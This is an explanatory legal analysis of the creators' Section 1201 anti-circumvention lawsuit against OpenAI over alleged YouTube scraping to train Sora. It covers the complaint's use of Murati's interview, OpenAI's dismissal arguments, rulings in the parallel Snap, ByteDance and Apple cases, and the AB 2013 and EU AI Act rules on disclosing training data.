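Paragraph 64 of Ted Entertainment's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) quotes Murati as saying, "We used publicly available data…" The ellipsis replaces the words "and licensed data". The complaint adds that she repeatedly refused to clarify whether OpenAI had used YouTube videos, and states, "This evasion was deliberate." A footnote makes the same cut and presents "publicly available" as her answer to the question about YouTube, although she said it in answer to Stern's broader opening question.

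In their complaint, the plaintiffs never mention that Murati said she was not sure, which is the main evidence against deliberate evasion. This omission matters more than leaving out the licensed data, since nobody claims that OpenAI had a licence from these creators. In the published transcript, she refuses to give details once, when Stern asks about Shutterstock.

The quotation helps the plaintiffs explain why they know so little. They acknowledge that they don't yet know the full extent of OpenAI's downloading and expect to learn it in discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence. They make many of their allegations "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use when they have grounds to suspect something but cannot yet prove it. Judges tend to be more willing to accept such allegations when the defendant holds the facts.

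Concealment would not prove that OpenAI used YouTube, though. Murati could have been hiding some other source, or following a policy of naming none.

The quotation also makes the complaint specific to OpenAI. The same creators filed nearly identical complaints against Amazon and Apple, according to Law360's *YouTube Creators Say Amazon, OpenAI, Apple Scrape For AI*, and much of the text could apply to any company with a video generator.

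The plaintiffs rely on OpenAI's system card to argue that the company did use YouTube. They treat the phrase "industry-standard machine learning datasets" as an admission and infer that OpenAI used HowTo100M, HD-VILA-100M, HD-VG-130M and Panda-70M. To support this inference, Ted Entertainment points to Open-Sora and Open-Sora Plan, two open-source projects that tried to reproduce Sora. Both trained on Panda-70M, and Open-Sora also used HD-VG-130M.

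This shows that the datasets were useful for imitating Sora. But the two teams published their papers in late 2024, long after OpenAI's preview, and unlike OpenAI, they had to use public data. The plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI scraped YouTube independently of the four datasets, but they give less support for this claim.

The link datasets also help the plaintiffs because anyone can look up which videos they list. By the plaintiffs' count, Panda-70M includes 155 videos from h3h3 Productions and eight of Fisher's. If OpenAI used none of the four datasets, the plaintiffs would need another way to show that it took their videos in particular.

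### Why they sued under Section 1201

Section 1201 forbids circumventing a technical measure only if the measure "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. A measure qualifies if, in normal operation, a person has to apply some information or process, with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access to the work. A password is a simple example.

Viewers don't see most of YouTube's measures. According to the plaintiffs, YouTube's player has to unscramble the address of the video file, the links it uses soon expire, and the request must include proof that it came from an approved program. YouTube may also block computers that request too many videos, or make them pass a test meant to tell people from machines.

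The plaintiffs sued under Section 1201 rather than for copyright infringement. The owner of a US work generally has to register it with the Copyright Office before suing for infringement, and the complaint acknowledges that most YouTube videos are unregistered. The plaintiffs argue that Section 1201 has no such requirement, so a case brought under it could cover far more creators. They also argue that fair use is no defence to circumvention. If they are right, OpenAI could not use its main legal argument for training on material without permission.

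An earlier case shows the difficulty of suing under state law instead. David Millette, a YouTube creator, sued OpenAI in August 2024 over its alleged use of video transcripts to train ChatGPT. In December 2024 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss his claims under California's unfair competition law, arguing that federal copyright law overrides them and that Millette had shown neither economic injury nor deceptive conduct (Law360, *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal Of YouTube UCL Claims, Says Injury, Conduct Lacking*, 2024). A claim under Section 1201 avoids the first objection because Section 1201 is federal law. Millette's suit was also about words spoken in videos, so it would have revealed little about Sora even if it had succeeded.

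Under the statute, damages for circumvention range from $200 to $2,500 per act. The plaintiffs ask for the maximum but do not give a total, which would depend heavily on what counts as an act. The more familiar maximum of $150,000 per work applies to wilful infringement.

They argue that OpenAI had to download each clip separately, so HD-VG-130M alone would involve about 130 million acts. Even at $200 each, that comes to $26 billion. But they also say the clips come from 1,549,408 videos, and a company could download each video once and cut it up afterwards. Counting videos instead of clips gives a range of roughly $310 million to $3.9 billion. These figures all assume that OpenAI used the whole dataset and that every video belongs to someone in the class.

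### OpenAI's case for dismissal

OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. The creators responded on 24 August 2026 with Ted Entertainment's *Plaintiffs’ Opposition to Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs’ Class Action Complaint* (2026), which attributes three arguments to the company. This is an opponent's summary, so OpenAI may have made its points more persuasively.

OpenAI mainly argues that nothing controls access to a video that anyone can watch for free. The plaintiffs reply that watching a video is different from obtaining the file. They say every viewer passes through YouTube's measures but doesn't notice because the player handles them automatically.

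The plaintiffs cite a 2017 appeals court ruling against VidAngel, a company that decrypted film discs to make digital copies. The court held that the decryption was circumvention even though people who bought the discs could already watch the films on an ordinary player. OpenAI cites a 2004 ruling about Lexmark printers, in which another appeals court found that an authentication code did not control access to the printer's software because anyone could read it directly from the printer's memory.

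The VidAngel case is the closer match if every route to a YouTube file goes through the protections. But OpenAI contends that a sophisticated user of an ordinary browser can find the file's address despite them. If the evidence showed that this was easy and needed no unscrambling, YouTube would look more like the printer.

OpenAI also argues that YouTube's measures control copying, not access. This could decide the case, because Section 1201 forbids bypassing access controls, but for measures that only prevent copying, it forbids supplying the tools to bypass them and not the bypassing itself. If so, OpenAI could have bypassed every protection on the site without breaking this law. Nvidia, which is being sued by the same creators, explained in its own motion that the law makes this distinction because a ban on bypassing copy controls would have impeded legal copying, according to MLex's *Nvidia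 moves to dismiss US claims over scraping of YouTube* (2026). The plaintiffs answer that one measure can control both access and copying. They quote OpenAI as accepting this in principle, so the dispute is over whether YouTube's measures do both.

OpenAI's third argument is that the plaintiffs have not adequately alleged that the protections were in place when it obtained the videos. The plaintiffs reply that YouTube applied them automatically when each video was uploaded, and that a complaint need not give the date of the circumvention or name the tools. They would struggle to do either, since OpenAI has never publicly confirmed that it downloaded YouTube videos for Sora.

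OpenAI accuses the creators of disguising a copying claim to avoid the question of fair use. It also cites a 2017 case in which Ted Entertainment's owners, Ethan and Hila Klein, relied on fair use themselves. That case has no bearing on whether YouTube's measures control access.

None of the three arguments is a denial. As Ted Entertainment describes the motion, OpenAI asserts that it never encountered a human-verification test for the plaintiffs' works and that it used session credentials as intended. It would be a mistake to treat this as an admission, especially in an opponent's paraphrase, even though it sounds a lot like an account of how OpenAI got the videos. At this stage a court assumes the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation, so OpenAI can argue about how downloading would have worked without conceding that it downloaded anything.

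Judge Beth Labson Freeman is due to hear the motion in San Jose on 17 December 2026.

### How judges have ruled so far

The creators have brought the same claim against several companies. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Apple, Amazon seek dismissal of Ted Entertainment's DMCA anti-circumvention cases* (2026) lists six suits, against Apple, Amazon, Nvidia, Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI. A seventh suit is against Snap.

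The Snap ruling is the most relevant to OpenAI. On 19 August 2026 Judge André Birotte Jr. ruled that Snap must face the claim that it scraped YouTube videos to train video generators (MediaPost, *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle*, 2026). He found it plausible that each of the same five kinds of protection controlled access. In the passages that Ted Entertainment quotes, he wrote that YouTube's barriers might be modest but "they are barriers nonetheless," and he rejected the idea that an access control must be something the user notices, such as a paywall or password prompt.

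Two more rulings followed in October. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley let the ByteDance case continue, according to MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026). Her finding may be narrower than Birotte's, since she thought it plausible that ByteDance had circumvented "at least some" of the protections, according to Law360. A week later Judge Richard Seeborg let the Apple case continue, MediaPost reported. A federal judge in New York has also refused to dismiss a proposed class action against Runway, which makes AI video tools, according to Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*.

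In April Judge Alvin Hellerstein had already allowed Sony Music to pursue the same theory against Udio, an AI music generator that Sony claimed had got around YouTube's protections. Udio had argued, like OpenAI, that the protections only prevent copying, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator’s Dismissal Bid* (2026).

These decisions make the OpenAI case more likely to survive, though they do not bind Freeman. At least one judge has sounded more sceptical. *US judge questions if Nvidia AI training lawsuit is copyright dispute* (Miller, 2026) reports that, at a hearing in the Nvidia case on 23 July, the judge pressed the creators on whether their complaint was really about copyright infringement.

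All the rulings came before the companies had to produce evidence, and they help the creators more on the law than on the facts. If YouTube's measures control access in the Snap case, they presumably do in the OpenAI case too. But Snap's own researchers helped make Panda-70M, while the link between OpenAI and any of the four datasets is inferred from one phrase.

OpenAI has already won one dispute over Section 1201. Ziff Davis, which publishes technology and gaming sites, accused OpenAI of ignoring the sites' robots.txt instructions. The court's *Opinion and Order* (2025) dismissed that claim on 15 December. In the passage quoted by Sookman (2025), the judge reasoned that robots.txt is only a request. A program can ignore it and load the page without doing anything else, so the file is more like a "keep out" sign than a lock.

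A system that detects and blocks automated programs is closer to a lock. In July 2026 another judge let Reddit pursue claims against SerpApi, a scraping company, and Perplexity, which makes an AI answer engine. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) explains that the protections on Google's search results could count as access controls even though people could see the same content freely.

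The two rulings are compatible. Under them, OpenAI probably did not violate Section 1201 if it merely ignored YouTube's written instructions to crawlers. To prove a violation, the creators need evidence that OpenAI got past a barrier that would otherwise have stopped it.

### Would the law now require an answer?

Journalists were using Murati's answer as shorthand for undisclosed training data long before the creators sued. In April 2024 BGR used it to explain why Mohan's warning mattered. On 10 May a PetaPixel headline said that OpenAI had "again" refused to say what it used, a word that makes most sense to readers who remember Murati's answer. The plaintiffs cite that article in the same paragraph as her interview. By then her "not sure" had come to be treated as a refusal, which supports an argument about corporate secrecy better than uncertainty does.

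When Stern asked her question, neither California nor the European Union had a disclosure rule in force that required OpenAI to answer it. Both now have such rules, though they differ in how much OpenAI must disclose.

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. Developers must name the sources or owners of the datasets, and disclose whether the datasets contain copyrighted material and whether they bought or licensed them. The law applies to systems released since 2022, so it covered the public versions of Sora.

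A company could comply with AB 2013 without mentioning YouTube. If it had trained on the YouTube videos listed in HD-VILA-100M, for example, it might name Microsoft, whose researchers compiled the list, as the source. The law does not define how specific a high-level summary has to be, and it sets no penalty of its own.

The EU's AI Act is more demanding. Providers of general-purpose models must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content, and the European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. Under the template, a large company has to name the biggest public datasets it used and list the top 10% of the internet domains it scraped, by amount of content taken. If OpenAI had scraped YouTube heavily for a video model, youtube.com would very likely be on that list, though creators still wouldn't learn whether their own videos were included.

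The obligation to publish a summary began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. Models that were on the EU market before the obligation began have until August 2027. OpenAI shut down Sora before that deadline, so it may never have to publish a summary for Sora Turbo. Sora 2 came out after the obligation began, so OpenAI should have published a summary if it placed that model on the EU market.

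Neither law applies to the model Murati was discussing, because OpenAI never released it to the public. OpenAI's system cards for later versions of Sora do not name YouTube.

### The case for keeping quiet

AI companies often defend secrecy about training data as protection for trade secrets. Choosing and filtering data is a large part of making a better model, and a detailed list of the data would help competitors copy that work. Elon Musk's company xAI made this argument when it sued at the end of 2025 to block AB 2013. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law.

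The argument is strongest for details such as how much footage a company took from each source and what it threw away. It is much weaker for naming YouTube as a source, because every competitor already knows the site has a lot of video and would gain very little from learning that OpenAI had used it.

Legal risk explains the silence better. The phrase about industry-standard datasets was one of the few specific details OpenAI disclosed about Sora's sources, and the creators based much of their case on it. A company's lawyers could reasonably conclude from this that disclosing any more detail raises the risk of another lawsuit.

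Critics can answer that the company's reason for staying silent gives no one else a reason to accept the silence. A creator who doesn't know whether OpenAI used her videos cannot ask for payment, object or decide whether to sue. Secrecy also protects a company most when its use of the material was unlawful, since it would have much less to fear from disclosure if a court found the use lawful.

If Freeman lets the case go ahead, the creators can ask for the download records and dataset lists that would answer Stern's question. But courts often let companies mark such records as confidential, so the lawyers might learn whether OpenAI used YouTube videos long before the public does.
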